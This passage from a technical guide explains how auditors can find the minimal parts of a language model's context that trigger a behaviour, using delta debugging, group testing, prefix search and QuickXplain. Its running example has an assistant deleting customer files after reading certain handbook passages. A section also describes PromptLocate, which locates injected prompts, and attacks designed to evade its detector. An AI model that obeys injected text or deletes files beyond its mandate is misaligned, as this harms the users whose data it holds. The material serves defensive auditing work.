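They then removed step 3, so that the search tests only complements. The proof of 1-minimality still holds because it uses only step 4. This cut the number of tests on the browser pages by 35–40%, even with the cache in place, and the final pages were just as small. They found that keeping a single block had worked only in the first round, where each half is the other's complement.

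For a monotone behaviour, this is because each new block, when the search doubles k, lies inside an old block that has just failed to trigger the behaviour, so the new block cannot trigger it either. Uneven splits can produce an exception. Testing only complements takes 12 tests instead of 16 on the handbook, and 37 instead of 51 for the first and last of 256 passages. Step 3 is worth keeping mainly when the auditor suspects that some passages suppress the behaviour, since a small block can then trigger it even if a larger one did not.

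Running tests in parallel saves time but uses more queries. The fastest variants cut the running time on the browser pages by roughly three quarters or more. But a parallel search starts tests before earlier results show whether they are needed, and on the 3,791-line page the number of tests rose from 831 to as many as 5,670 with up to 64 running at once. Parallel search therefore suits an auditor who is short of time better than one who is short of money.

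Another variant, *WDD: Weighted Delta Debugging*, takes the size of each unit into account when choosing where to split the input. It assumes that a unit holding half of the text is more likely to matter than one holding 1%. That seems reasonable for program code, but less so for a context with an injected instruction, which may be one line among long, harmless documents.

### ProbDD: choosing the block by expected gain

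ddmin follows a fixed schedule and learns little from its failures. In the Python example it tried to remove line 8, which the error needs, 13 times. Wang, Shen and colleagues designed ProbDD to avoid this. It gives each unit i a probability p_i that the trigger needs it. All units start at the same value, which can be the expected size of the trigger divided by n.

The model assumes that the behaviour is an AND over one set of units and that the units' probabilities are independent. Removing a block R from the current set then works only if the trigger needs nothing in R, and the expected number of units removed is

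gain(R) = |R| × ∏_{i∈R} (1 − p_i)

To find the best block, ProbDD sorts the units by probability and adds them to R, lowest first, until the gain begins to fall. It then tests the current set without R. If the answer is yes, those units go for good. If it is no, at least one unit in R matters, and each p_i in R rises to

p_i / (1 − ∏_{j∈R} (1 − p_j))

by Bayes' rule. A no on a block of one unit puts that unit's probability at 1. The search stops when only units with probability 1 remain.

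In the handbook example, guessing that two of the eight passages are guilty gives each passage a starting probability of 0.25. Removing four passages has an expected gain of 4 × 0.75⁴ ≈ 1.27, and removing five has 1.19, so ProbDD tries four. Suppose it settles ties in favour of the earlier passage. Removing passages 1 to 4 fails, as does removing 5 to 8, and every probability rises to 0.37. The best block now has two passages. Removing {1, 2} fails, removing {3, 4} and then {5, 6} works, and removing {7, 8} fails. The four remaining passages now each have a probability of 0.61, so ProbDD tries them one at a time, keeping 1, dropping 2 and 7, and keeping 8, for a total of ten tests.

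ProbDD isn't tied to fixed boundaries, so it can also escape some of ddmin's dead ends. In a sample run on the Python program, it found lines 3 and 8 in eight tests. This run was lucky because it removed lines 4 to 7 together on its second test. With a random first block of four, the chance of removing those lines together within two tests is 2 in 70.

The number of tests ProbDD runs grows at most in proportion to n, whereas ddmin's bound grows with n². In the original experiments, Wang, Shen and colleagues replaced ddmin with ProbDD in two program reducers. HDD, which works on parse trees, took 63% less time with ProbDD and produced results 59% smaller. CHISEL, which reduces C programs, took 45% less time and produced results 12% smaller. The times cover only the cases that both versions finished within three hours.

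*Deep Dive into Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2024) later found that ProbDD's probabilities in effect only count how many times each unit has been in a block that could not be removed. Suppose all units have the same small probability p. The block with the best expected gain then has about 1/p units, and the chance that the trigger needs none of them is about (1 − p)^(1/p), which is close to 1/e, or 0.37. If removing the block stops the behaviour, the update divides p by 1 − 0.37, so p grows by a factor of about 1.58 whatever its value was, and the next block is about 63% as large. With 200 passages and a starting value of 0.01, the block sizes are 100, 63, 40, 25 and so on, which the auditor could calculate before the first query. CDD, a simpler algorithm that uses plain counters, performed as well as ProbDD.

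In the same analysis, ProbDD ran 52% fewer tests than ddmin across 76 benchmarks, but took only 27% less time. Part of the reduction in tests probably has the same cause as Hodován and Kiss's, since ProbDD also never tests a small block alone.

ProbDD guarantees a 1-minimal result only for monotone behaviours. Once a unit reaches probability 1, the search never tries to remove it again, even if later deletions make it unnecessary. The analysis found that 76 of 6,871 runs ended on a result that wasn't 1-minimal. An auditor can make the result 1-minimal by trying to remove each unit of the final trigger on its own, and starting over if any removal works. Each pass over a four-unit trigger takes at most four tests, and the cache may already hold some of the results.

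### Skipping tests whose answer seems predictable

An auditor who assumes monotonicity can skip every subset of a context that has already given no. Only eight of the 16 different tests in the handbook trace then need a query. If the assumption is false, the auditor may skip a test that would have given yes.

Tao and Xue's method, Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment (PMA), makes the skipping depend on how monotone the behaviour has looked so far. It keeps a score M, which starts at 0. When a test gives yes, PMA checks whether any larger set containing the same units has given no. It lowers M by one if so, since that breaks monotonicity, and otherwise raises it by one. When the search proposes a subset of an earlier no, PMA skips it with probability

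1 / (1 + e^(−M))

This is 0.5 at the start, 0.73 after one clean yes and 0.95 after three.

In Tao and Xue's run on the eight-line program, PMA skipped 16 of ddmin's 28 tests and ran the other 12, one of which, {1, 2}, was a repeat. They left out an exact cache because comparing sets takes time, but for an auditor a lookup takes almost no time compared with a query, so it makes sense to use both PMA and an exact cache.

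On 30 C programs, adding PMA to CHISEL cut the number of tests by 80.5% on average and the time by 59.2%. PMA took 22% less time than ProbDD but ran 13% more tests. PMA was faster because ProbDD does more computation between tests. For an auditor who pays for each query and waits seconds for the reply, ProbDD's lower number of tests should matter more than the computation time PMA saves.

In one case that Tao and Xue examined, PMA was reducing a program that exposed a bug in the Clang compiler and skipped four tests that would have given yes. Its final program was 1.3% larger than CHISEL's. For one of the four, the larger set had failed only because it used a label that it no longer defined. Removing that use made the program valid again and the bug came back, so the earlier no was really an unresolved test. With a language model, the equivalent is a reply asking what a broken sentence means,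 and an auditor shouldn't skip smaller subsets because of such a reply.

PMA is also slow to detect its own errors. Its score falls only when it tests a subset of an input that didn't trigger the behaviour and finds that the subset does. After four clean results, PMA skips 98% of these tests, so it has little chance of finding evidence against monotonicity.

| Method | Tests run on the eight passages | Is the result 1-minimal? |
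|---|---|---|
| ddmin, no cache | 28 | Always |
| ddmin with a cache | 16 | Always |
| Complements only, with a cache | 12 | Always |
| PMA, as in Tao and Xue's run | 12 | If the behaviour is monotone |
| ProbDD, starting at 0.25 | 10 | If the behaviour is monotone |
| ddmin with a cache, skipping every subset of a no | 8 | If the behaviour is monotone |

The measured savings all come from shrinking programs, XML files and web pages, and none from language models. Tao and Xue's C programs averaged about 87,000 tokens, and the reduced versions still averaged about 14,000. An auditor's context of 200 passages with a trigger of two or three is a much smaller problem, and most ways of cutting it leave something the model can read. The percentages therefore shouldn't be expected to carry over. A cache will probably still help, because ddmin repeats tests. Testing only complements will probably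 help too, as long as the behaviour is close to monotone.

### Stopping before the end

Every set that ddmin accepts has triggered the behaviour in a test, so the current set is always a trigger. If the auditor runs out of queries, the result is still valid, though it may not be 1-minimal. MacIver describes nearly all reducers as local searches of this kind, which stop when no further change works or when the user loses interest. In the handbook example with a cache, an auditor limited to ten queries would be left with {1, 2, 7, 8}, which is half the context and contains both passages responsible for the behaviour.

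Most of the shrinking tends to happen early. In one of Zeller's cases, a file of a million characters crashed FLEX, a Unix tool that generates text scanners. ddmin cut the file to 2,122 characters in 494 tests, then took more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more character. In another case, the first two tests cut a C program that crashed the GCC compiler from 755 characters to 188, and the next 731 cut it to 77. Late tests mostly confirm that nothing else can be removed. An auditor who stops early gives up that confirmation, but for many purposes a short trigger with one or two unnecessary passages is good enough to read and understand.

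If the search is interrupted, the report should list which units the auditor has tried removing from the final set. If that set has six passages and removing any one of four stops the behaviour, only the other two might be unnecessary. If the behaviour is monotone, a unit is also known to be necessary when removing it alone from an earlier, larger set stopped the behaviour.

### When to use ddmin

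ddmin suits an auditor who wants one small trigger, knows little about how the units interact, and can afford somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred tests. It is most useful when the trigger probably has several units in different places. If a single unit is responsible, or the behaviour is reliably monotone and the trigger small, binary search gets there with fewer queries. Researchers have already used ddmin on refusals and on prompts, where the inputs are short enough for the full search to be affordable.

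The test also has to be reliable, because ddmin cannot undo a cut made after a false positive. The version that tests only complements, with a cache, is a sensible default for a first attempt because it keeps the guarantee and needs no starting guess about the size of the trigger. ProbDD or CDD is a good option when there are hundreds of units and the auditor has a rough idea of how many matter, provided a few queries remain for the final check.

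## Finding a few responsible units with group tests and binary search

ddmin assumes almost nothing about how the units interact, and this costs queries. An auditor who can assume that the behaviour is monotone, or that it follows a plain AND or OR, can usually find a small trigger with fewer tests. The theory behind these faster searches is group testing, which is about half a century older than delta debugging.

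### Group tests on a context

In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed screening US Army recruits for syphilis by mixing blood samples from several men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears the whole group, and a positive one means that at least one man in it is infected. Because few recruits had the disease, this would need fewer tests than testing each man separately. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026) surveys the theory that grew out of this idea. In the standard problem, k of n items are "defective", and a test on a group is positive exactly when the group contains a defective item.

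In an audit, the items are units, and the defective items are the members of M, the set that matters in an AND or an OR. The right kind of group test depends on whether the behaviour follows an AND or an OR.

| Structure | What the auditor sends | Positive result | What M is |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: any member of M is enough | Only the group | The behaviour appears | The minimal removal set |
| AND: every member of M is needed | Everything except the group | The behaviour stops | The minimal trigger |

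Under OR, sending a group alone produces the behaviour exactly when the group contains a member of M. Under AND, removing a group stops the behaviour exactly when the group contains a needed unit. Using the wrong kind of test gives little information. In the handbook, where passages 1 and 8 together make the assistant delete files, sending only passages 1 to 4 doesn't trigger the deletion, even though passage 1 is needed. Removing them stops the deletion, which shows that at least one of them is needed.

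The auditor can sometimes rule out one of the structures by testing each half of the context alone. If both halves produce the behaviour, it isn't an AND, because two separate halves can't both contain all of M. If neither does, it isn't an OR, because at least one half must contain a member of M. Ruling out one structure doesn't establish the other, since a behaviour can mix the two.

The link between keeping and removing holds for every monotone behaviour. Define a new test on removed groups:

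g(R) = yes exactly when f(U∖R) = no.

If f is monotone, so is g, because removing more units can't bring the behaviour back. Any search that finds a minimal trigger by querying f therefore finds a minimal removal set when it queries g instead. *The Sets of Power* calls these removal sets "minimal breaks" and applies the standard algorithms to them in this way. An auditor who wants a repair can run the same searches with the answers swapped.

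Fariha, Nath and Meliou (2020), in *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging*, used removal tests of this kind to find the causes of program failures that occur only on some runs. They started with events, such as a method running too slowly, that occurred in every failed run and in no successful one. They then forced a group of these events to happen as they do in successful runs. If the failure stopped, the group contained a cause. They also recorded which events came before which, so one result could often rule out events outside the group. In a connector for the PostgreSQL database, the search found three causes among 14 events in five rounds.

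Over six such cases, the method took 89 rounds, compared with 176 for ordinary group testing. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because 176 is a worst-case figure and 89 is the number of rounds actually used. The method also assumes a single root cause with a fixed chain of effects, which makes every event in the chain necessary, as in an AND.

### How few tests could be enough

A sequence of T yes-or-no answers can come out in at most 2^T ways. If the search must always be right, each possible set of k units has to give a different sequence, so

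T ≥ log₂ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from n. For 200 passages of which five matter, C(200, 5) is 2,535,650,040 and its logarithm is about 31.2. No method can guarantee the right answer in fewer than 32 tests, however cleverly it picks the groups.

Guessing doesn't help much with fewer tests than that number. Aldridge and colleagues show that when every set of k units is equally likely, the chance of success with T tests is at most 2^T / C(n, k). With 30 tests the limit is 42%, and with 25 it is just over 1%. The limit also applies to ddmin and any other search that uses only yes-or-no answers, because an AND is one of the behaviours these searches must handle. An auditor can beat it only by knowing beforehand that some passages are more likely than others to be responsible.

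For the handbook, C(8, 2) is 28, so at least five tests are necessary. ddmin with a cache took 16.

### Splitting the groups

Dorfman's scheme has two stages. The auditor divides the context into groups and tests each group once, then tests every unit in the positive groups separately. With the best group size, this takes about 2√(nk) tests. For 200 passages in groups of seven, it takes 29 group tests and at most 35 single ones, so at most 64 in all.

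Binary splitting needs fewer tests. The auditor tests half of a group that has tested positive and continues with that half if it is also positive. Otherwise, the other half must contain a defective unit, so the auditor continues there without testing it. Eight tests are enough to isolate one passage among 200. The auditor then tests all the remaining passages as one group and starts again if the result is positive. Finding k defective units among n takes about k log₂ n tests, plus a few per unit found. For five passages among 200, the total is at most 45 if the auditor has already tested the full and the empty context.

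The first tests in each round are a poor use of queries. If four more of the 199 remaining passages matter, a test on all 199 is certain to be positive, and a test on half of them nearly so. Frank Hwang's generalised binary splitting avoids this by starting with groups of about n/k units, which are positive roughly as often as they are negative. This lowers the total to

k log₂(n/k) + O(k)

where O(k) stands for a few extra tests per defective unit. For large n and comparatively small k, that is as good as the counting limit allows.

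Aldridge (2019), in *Rates of Adaptive Group Testing in the Linear Regime*, analyses a simple version that is easy to run by hand:

1. Choose a group size m that is a power of two.
2. Test the next m units as a group.
3. If the result is negative, clear them all.
4. If it is positive, use binary splitting to find one defective unit, and return any units still in doubt to the list.
5. Repeat until the list is empty.

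A negative group costs one test and clears m units. A positive group costs 1 + log₂ m tests and, at worst, settles only the defective unit. The worst case is therefore about

(n − k)/m + (1 + log₂ m)k

For 200 passages with five defective, the best m is 32. If the auditor treats the last, smaller group like the others, the search takes at most 37 tests, five more than the theoretical minimum.

Another advantage of this search under AND is that each query removes at most 32 passages and leaves at least 168, so the input stays close to the original context. The objection that reduced inputs are unnatural therefore mostly doesn't apply. However, long inputs take more computation per query, and the finding that these five passages form a trigger depends on the AND assumption. One more query, containing only the five passages, can check that finding.

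Group tests lose their advantage when a large share of the units matters. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that once at least 36.9% of the units matter, no design that must always be right needs fewer tests than testing units one at a time. An auditor who has cut a context to ten passages and suspects that half of them matter should remove each in turn.

### Sending all the tests at once

Binary splitting is adaptive, meaning each group depends on earlier results. If each query takes 30 seconds, 37 queries in sequence take over 18 minutes. A non-adaptive design fixes all the groups in advance, so the auditor can send every query at the same time.

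Aldridge (2012), in *Adaptive Group Testing as Channel Coding with Feedback*, notes that finding k defective units among n with certainty takes on the order of k log n tests with an adaptive design, and at least on the order of k² log n / log k with a non-adaptive one. At the scale of an audit, this difference can remove the benefit of group testing. For 200 passages, five of them defective, a standard random construction with guaranteed success would use about 440 groups, while testing each passage separately takes only 200 tests.

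Allowing a small chance of error changes the result. The same paper shows that adaptive designs then have little advantage for large n. Suppose the auditor puts each passage into each group at random with probability 1/6, and afterwards clears every passage that appears in a negative group. One group clears a given harmless passage with probability

1/6 × (5/6)⁵ ≈ 0.067

because it must contain that passage and none of the five that matter. After 120 groups, the chance that any of the 195 harmless passages is still uncleared is below 5%. More elaborate ways of reading the results need fewer groups. Dorfman's scheme is a sensible compromise, with 64 tests in two batches, and it was also the most widely used form of pooled testing during the Covid-19 pandemic.

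All these designs assume that no test gives a wrong answer. When outputs are random, one false negative can rule out a passage that matters, so the auditor needs to repeat queries or use a design that tolerates errors.

### Prefix search

Classical group testing works only when the behaviour is a plain AND or OR of the input's units, but prefix search works for any monotone behaviour and doesn't require the auditor to know the size of the trigger.

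1. Put the units in a list and start with an empty set K of kept units.
2. Use binary search to find the shortest prefix of the list, possibly an empty one, that produces the behaviour together with K.
3. If that prefix is empty, stop and return K.
4. Otherwise add the last unit of the prefix to K, discard everything after it, and return to step 2 with the units before it.

Binary search works in step 2 because, for a monotone behaviour, lengthening a prefix can turn a no into a yes but never the reverse. The auditor tests a prefix of middle length, then searches shorter prefixes after a yes and longer ones after a no. The last unit of the shortest working prefix is necessary within that prefix, because the behaviour is absent without it. Rodler (2020), in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, calls this unit a "transition element".

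On the handbook, the search takes six tests.

| Test | Passages sent | Behaviour | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | No | The prefix must be longer than four |
| 2 | 1 to 6 | No | It must be longer than six |
| 3 | 1 to 7 | No | It needs all eight, so keep passage 8 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 and 8 | Yes | Discard 4 to 7 |
| 5 | 1 and 8 | Yes | Discard 2 and 3 |
| 6 | 8 | No | Keep passage 1 and stop |

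The search works even though passages 1 and 8 are in different halves. Once it has found passage 8, it includes that passage in every later test, so it only has to find the one other passage needed.

If the behaviour is monotone, the final set K is subset-minimal. K is a trigger because the search stops only when K alone produces the behaviour. Let u be any unit in K. When the search found u, the units already kept, together with all the units before u in the list, did not produce the behaviour. These units include all of K∖{u}, because every unit found later comes before u in the list. By monotonicity, K∖{u} does not produce the behaviour either. This holds for every u, so K is 1-minimal, and for a monotone behaviour a 1-minimal trigger is also subset-minimal.

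Each round of binary search takes at most log₂ n tests, rounded up. There are k rounds that each find a unit, and there may be one more that finds nothing, which gives at most

(k + 1)⌈log₂ n⌉

tests. For 200 passages and a trigger of five, the limit is 48. Testing K alone at the start of each new round, before the binary search, lowers it to 45, although the handbook then takes seven tests instead of six.

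The auditor can search the passages in any order and still send the selected ones in their original order. If the context contains several triggers, the order affects which one the search finds, as it does with ddmin, because the search returns a trigger that lies inside the first working prefix. Running the search in both directions is a quick but unreliable way to notice a second trigger.

For a chat log, the original order has a practical advantage because the first round then sends only the opening part of a real conversation, which the model could have received in normal use.

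If the behaviour isn't monotone, the search still returns a trigger, because it stops only at a set for which a query has returned yes. But the trigger may contain unnecessary units, so the auditor should finish by trying to remove each unit of K in turn, as after ProbDD.

### QuickXplain

Ulrich Junker published a related search, QuickXplain, in 2004. He designed it to explain why a set of constraints has no solution, and programmers have since used it for many other problems. His paper did not fully prove that the search works, but Rodler gave a proof that covers any monotone property.

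QuickXplain can find a trigger that crosses the cut, because it keeps one half in place while it searches the other:

1. Cut the list into a left and a right half.
2. Keep the whole left half and find which units of the right half are still needed.
3. Keep only those units from the right half and find which units of the left half are needed.
4. Search each half in the same way, cutting it again until single units remain.

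Before searching a part, the algorithm tests whether the units it is keeping already produce the behaviour. If they do, it skips that part.

Rodler's example has eight units and two minimal triggers, {3, 4, 7} and {4, 5, 8}. QuickXplain finds the first in nine tests, and prefix search takes ten. On the handbook, QuickXplain takes eight tests and prefix search takes six. Both methods return subset-minimal results because they keep a unit only after a test shows that the behaviour is absent without it.

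*An Efficient Diagnosis Algorithm for Inconsistent Constraint Sets* (2021) gives the number of tests in the worst case as

2k log₂(n/k) + 2k

and in the best case as log₂(n/k) + 2k. For 200 passages and a trigger of five, these are about 63 and 15. The best case occurs when the needed units sit close together, because the algorithm can then discard large parts of the list at once. QuickXplain is therefore attractive when the units are sentences and the auditor suspects a single injected paragraph. Prefix search has the lower limit when the needed units are scattered. FastDiag, the algorithm that the same paper introduces, finds minimal removal sets directly, and its worst-case formula is the same with the size of the removal set in place of k.

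| Method | Behaviours it suits | Tests for n = 200, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit at a time | AND or OR | 200, in one batch |
| Random groups | AND or OR | 120, in one batch, with up to a 5% risk of extra units |
| Dorfman's scheme | AND or OR | At most 64, in two batches |
| Binary splitting | AND or OR | At most 45, in sequence |
| Splitting from groups of 32 | AND or OR | At most 37, in sequence |
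| Prefix search | Any monotone behaviour | At most 48, in sequence |
| QuickXplain | Any monotone behaviour | About 15 to 63, in sequence |

A search that assumes only monotonicity needs about ten more tests than one that assumes an AND or OR. The extra tests are worth running when the auditor doesn't know how the units combine, so prefix search is the better default for small triggers.

There is some evidence that QuickXplain works when a language model answers the queries. In *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) gave models sets of about 30 factual claims, some of which contradicted each other. Each test asked the model whether a subset was consistent, and QuickXplain used the answers to find a small conflicting set. The program then deleted a claim from that set and repeated the process until the model judged the remaining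 claims consistent. For comparison, they also asked each model to pick out the largest consistent subset in a single reply.

The single reply tended to discard too many claims. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 62% of the VitaminC claims it should have kept, compared with 96% with the search. On the FEVER dataset the gains were smaller, and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better without the search. He and colleagues used one call per test and no repeats, so the method worked despite some wrong answers. But the planted VitaminC conflicts were all pairs, which is an easy case. The scores measure the claims that remained at the end, so they don't show how often each conflict was minimal.

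### PromptLocate: searching with a detector

In *PromptLocate*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a prefix search to find injected prompts, which are instructions an attacker has hidden in text that a model will read. Their search queries a detector, a smaller model they trained to recognise injected instructions, instead of the model under attack. The method has three steps.

The program segments the text at sentence boundaries and, within sentences, wherever two neighbouring words differ enough in meaning. It measures the difference by the cosine similarity of the words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. Jia and colleagues chose the similarity threshold using 556 separate examples.

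To find injected instructions, the program uses an adapted version of DataSentinel as its detector. The detector prompts a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the reply lacks the key, the model has probably followed instructions in the text, so the detector flags it. The program uses binary search to find the shortest prefix that the detector flags, and treats the last segment of that prefix as injected. It removes this segment and repeats the search on the rest until the detector flags nothing.

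Unlike prefix search for a trigger, this method removes each segment it finds instead of keeping it. Removal is right for an OR, where each injected instruction is enough to set off the detector. If the program kept the first instruction, every later test would give yes and the search would never find the second. For an AND, the program should keep each segment it finds. Removing passage 8 from the handbook stops the behaviour, so the search would end without finding passage 1.

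The text of *PromptLocate* describes tests on whole prefixes, but its pseudocode tests only the segments in the current search interval. The results can differ when an instruction is split between segments. If half of it is in segment 4 of eight, half is in segment 5, and the detector needs both, testing whole prefixes correctly leads to segment 5. The pseudocode never includes both halves in the same test, so its search ends at segment 8.

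**Finding injected data.** An injected prompt often includes material for the model to work on, such as a sentence to classify, and a detector trained on instructions tends to miss it. The program therefore examines the segments after each injected instruction. It uses GPT-2, a small language model, to compare two probabilities for the text that comes later:

score = log P(later text without the suspect segments) − log P(later text with them)

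A positive score means the suspect segments make the later text less likely, so they probably don't belong. The program marks the shortest run of segments that has a positive score and whose removal leaves text the detector classifies as clean. If no run qualifies, it marks everything up to the next injected instruction.

Jia and colleagues tested PromptLocate on seven existing attacks from the OpenPromptInjection benchmark, with 4,900 contaminated texts for each. They scored the text it located by its word overlap with the true injection, on a scale from 0 to 1. PromptLocate scored between 0.94 and 0.98. Three methods that measure each segment's influence on the attacked model's output scored between 0.21 and 0.78.

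Removing the located text lowered the attacked model's average score on the attacker's task from between 0.28 and 0.50, depending on the attack, to between 0.06 and 0.08. Some of the remaining score is coincidental, since a model can give the attacker's desired answer by making an ordinary mistake.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which injections arrive in the results of an agent's tool calls, the overlap scores were 0.96 for banking tasks, 0.87 for travel, 0.86 for office work and 0.81 for the messaging service Slack. In Slack the method found only 73% of the injected words, but removing those words still cut the attack's success rate from 0.92 to 0.05. In one example it removed the attacker's request but left the greeting and signature, which were part of the injection but didn't make it work. A minimal trigger can therefore be smaller than the complete injection.

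How much group search helps depends on the detector. With the adapted detector, testing every segment separately gave an overlap of 0.96 on one attack, and group search gave 0.97. With the original DataSentinel, group search raised the overlap from 0.55 to 0.92. Group search helped most when an attacker spread one injected prompt over three of ten product reviews. Testing the reviews separately missed 32% of the contaminated ones and wrongly flagged 44% of the clean ones, while group search missed 2% and wrongly flagged 1%.

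Eight further attacks targeted particular steps. Four disrupted the segmentation, for example by scattering full stops through the injection. Two optimised the injected text to evade detection, and two disturbed the search for injected data by changing the order of the parts or mixing in clean text. Overlap stayed between 0.86 and 0.96, and after removal the attacks succeeded at a rate of at most 0.09. Optimising both the separator and the instruction against the detector also weakened the attack itself, which succeeded at a rate of 0.14 before any removal, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary attack it was based on.

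Jia and colleagues expect PromptLocate to be of limited use when the attacker's task is the same as the user's, because the attacker then needs no separate instruction. For example, a sentence criticising a book, added to a favourable review, can change a model's assessment of the review without looking like an injection.

Locating an injection with a detector took about 11 seconds on a modest graphics card and used no queries to the audited model. But the search finds the text the detector reacts to, which may not be the text that caused the behaviour. An auditor can check this with two tests on the audited model. Sending the context without the located text shows whether that text is a removal set, and sending the located text alone shows whether it is a trigger. If it is a trigger, prefix search can shorten it further, starting from a few sentences instead of 200 passages.

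## When parts act together, replace one another or suppress the behaviour

Prefix search and QuickXplain each return one trigger, which is guaranteed to be minimal only if the behaviour is monotone. A context can also contain several triggers, or text that stops the behaviour. Small changes to the eight-passage handbook show what happens in these cases. In the original version, the assistant deletes customer files exactly when it has both passage 1, which explains "spring cleaning", and passage 8, which asks for it.

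### A spare trigger

Suppose that passage 4 now contains an explicit request for the deletion. It triggers the behaviour alone, and passages 1 and 8 still trigger it as a pair. Removing any single passage from the full handbook changes nothing, because either passage 4 or the pair is always left. Leave-one-out therefore gives all eight passages an effect of zero, although three of them can help trigger the behaviour.

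The exact searches' errors are harder to notice. ddmin and prefix search both end on passage 4, which is a correct minimum trigger, but their results don't reveal the pair, passages 1 and 8. Running prefix search backwards doesn't help, because passage 4 sits between the other two. Prefix search finds the pair only if passage 4 comes after both 1 and 8, which happens in a third of random orders.

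A simple precaution is to remove the trigger just found and search again, as Carter, Mueller and colleagues did with the beer review. In this example, the new search returns {1, 8}. If the behaviour stops after the removal, there may still be a second trigger that shares a unit with the first. If {1, 8} and {1, 5} were both triggers, removing 1 and 8 together would disable both. Removing only one unit of the found trigger at a time avoids this, because {1, 5} still works when passage 8 alone is gone.

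### A passage that suppresses the behaviour

Now suppose that passage 4 is harmless again, passage 6 forbids deleting customer files, and passage 5 states that this rule has expired. The behaviour is no longer monotone:

f(S) = yes exactly when 1 and 8 are in S, and either 6 is not in S or 5 is.

The simplest deletion search goes through the passages once, in order, and drops each one whose removal leaves the behaviour intact. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, attribute this search to Dana Angluin and explain why one pass is enough for a monotone behaviour. If removing a passage from a trigger stops the behaviour, removing it from any smaller trigger inside that one also stops it, so the search never has to test a passage twice. For n passages, it takes n tests.

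On this handbook, the pass keeps passage 1 and drops 2, 3 and 4. It keeps 5, because without it passage 6 would block the deletion. Then it drops 6 and 7 and keeps 8. The result is {1, 5, 8}, although 1 and 8 suffice. Passage 5 was no longer needed once passage 6 was gone, but the pass had already tested it. A second pass over the three remaining passages removes passage 5.

Whether passage 5 belongs in the answer depends on the question. Blanc and colleagues study certificates, which are sets of units that guarantee the outcome whatever else is present. For a monotone behaviour, a certificate for "yes" is the same as a trigger. In this handbook, {1, 8} is a trigger but not a certificate, since adding passage 6 stops the behaviour, while {1, 5, 8} is both. Someone explaining why the assistant deleted files when given the whole handbook should mention passage 5, because removing that passage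 alone would have prevented the deletion. The smallest trigger doesn't contain passage 5, so the rule that a removal set must share a unit with every trigger fails here as well.

Suppression also increases the number of queries needed to find a certificate. Blanc and colleagues prove that finding a certificate of k units among n can take on the order of 2^k + k log n queries for some behaviours. Monotone behaviours need on the order of k log n, which *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (Gupta and Manoj, 2022) achieves with prefix search.

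Suppression can also occur in group testing. The survey *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) describes "inhibitors", items that hide the positive ones. A test is then positive only if the group contains a positive item and no inhibitor. As with ddmin, an auditor who suspects suppression should therefore test some small groups too.

### A smaller trigger inside a 1-minimal one

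In the last variation, passages 4 and 5 are the two halves of a table, and there is no rule against deleting files. If the assistant sees only one half, it asks for the other and does nothing else. If it sees both halves or neither, passages 1 and 8 trigger the deletion as before.

ddmin fails here for the same reason as with paired tags. Passages 4 and 5 fall in different blocks, so no cut removes both and leaves 1 and 8 in place. The search stops at {1, 4, 5, 8}, which is 1-minimal but contains {1, 8}.

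The auditor can test every subset of a trigger this short. Four units have 14 non-empty proper subsets, and standard ddmin has already tested the four single passages and the four sets of three, so only the six pairs remain. Testing them reveals {1, 8}. A trigger of ten units has 1,022 such subsets, which is usually too many to test, but removing its units two at a time takes 45 tests and finds any unwanted pair of this kind.

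### Finding every trigger

A monotone behaviour can contain many triggers, but it always has a simple form. It is an OR of ANDs, in which each AND is one subset-minimal trigger. For the handbook with the spare trigger,

f(S) = yes exactly when 4 ∈ S or {1, 8} ⊆ S.

Bshouty notes that every monotone function has exactly one such form without superfluous terms. *Non-Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hipergraph* (2015) explains that these terms are left out because, if {1} is a trigger, no test can show whether {1, 2} also belongs on the list. The subset-minimal triggers therefore describe the behaviour completely.

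The minimal removal sets describe it equally well. In this handbook they are {1, 4} and {4, 8}, the smallest sets that share a unit with both triggers. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) contains a three-rule classifier with exactly this pattern. Each list can be computed from the other, so a search can alternate between them. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* gives such a search for classifiers, and *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) gives one modelled on an algorithm called MARCO. An auditor can run it as follows:

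1. Start with an empty list of triggers and an empty list of minimal removal sets.
2. Choose a set H that shares a unit with every listed removal set and contains no listed trigger. H must have no unit to spare, meaning that dropping any unit would make it miss one of the removal sets.
3. Test H alone. If the answer is yes, add H to the triggers.
4. If it is no, the units outside H form a removal set. Shrink it to a minimal one and add that to the list.
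5. Repeat from step 2 until no such H exists.

| H | Behaviour | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | No | Removing all eight passages works, and this shrinks to {4, 8} |
| {4} | Yes | {4} is a trigger |
| {8} | No | Removing the other seven works, and this shrinks to {1, 4} |
| {1, 8} | Yes | {1, 8} is a trigger, and no further H exists |

Choosing H takes computation but no queries. The run above needs four tests plus two shrinking searches of at most nine tests each, if the auditor uses prefix search on removals. The total is at most 22 tests, compared with 256 for testing every subset. The list is complete when step 2 has no candidates left, because any missing trigger would share a unit with every listed removal set and so would contain another candidate.

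The list of subset-minimal triggers can be enormous. An input of n units can have as many as C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) of them, which is 70 for eight passages and about 9 × 10^58 for 200. The count reaches this maximum when any half of the passages is enough to trigger the behaviour.

Duplicated text is a more ordinary cause of large numbers of minimal triggers. Suppose an answer depends on ten facts and the context states each fact twice. A minimal trigger contains one copy of each fact, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 minimal triggers. There are only ten minimal removal sets, each made up of both copies of one fact. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* points out that, in general, when the sets of one kind don't overlap, there can be exponentially many of the other kind. When there are far fewer removal sets than triggers, as here, the auditor should find and report the removal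 sets.

### How hard the general problem is

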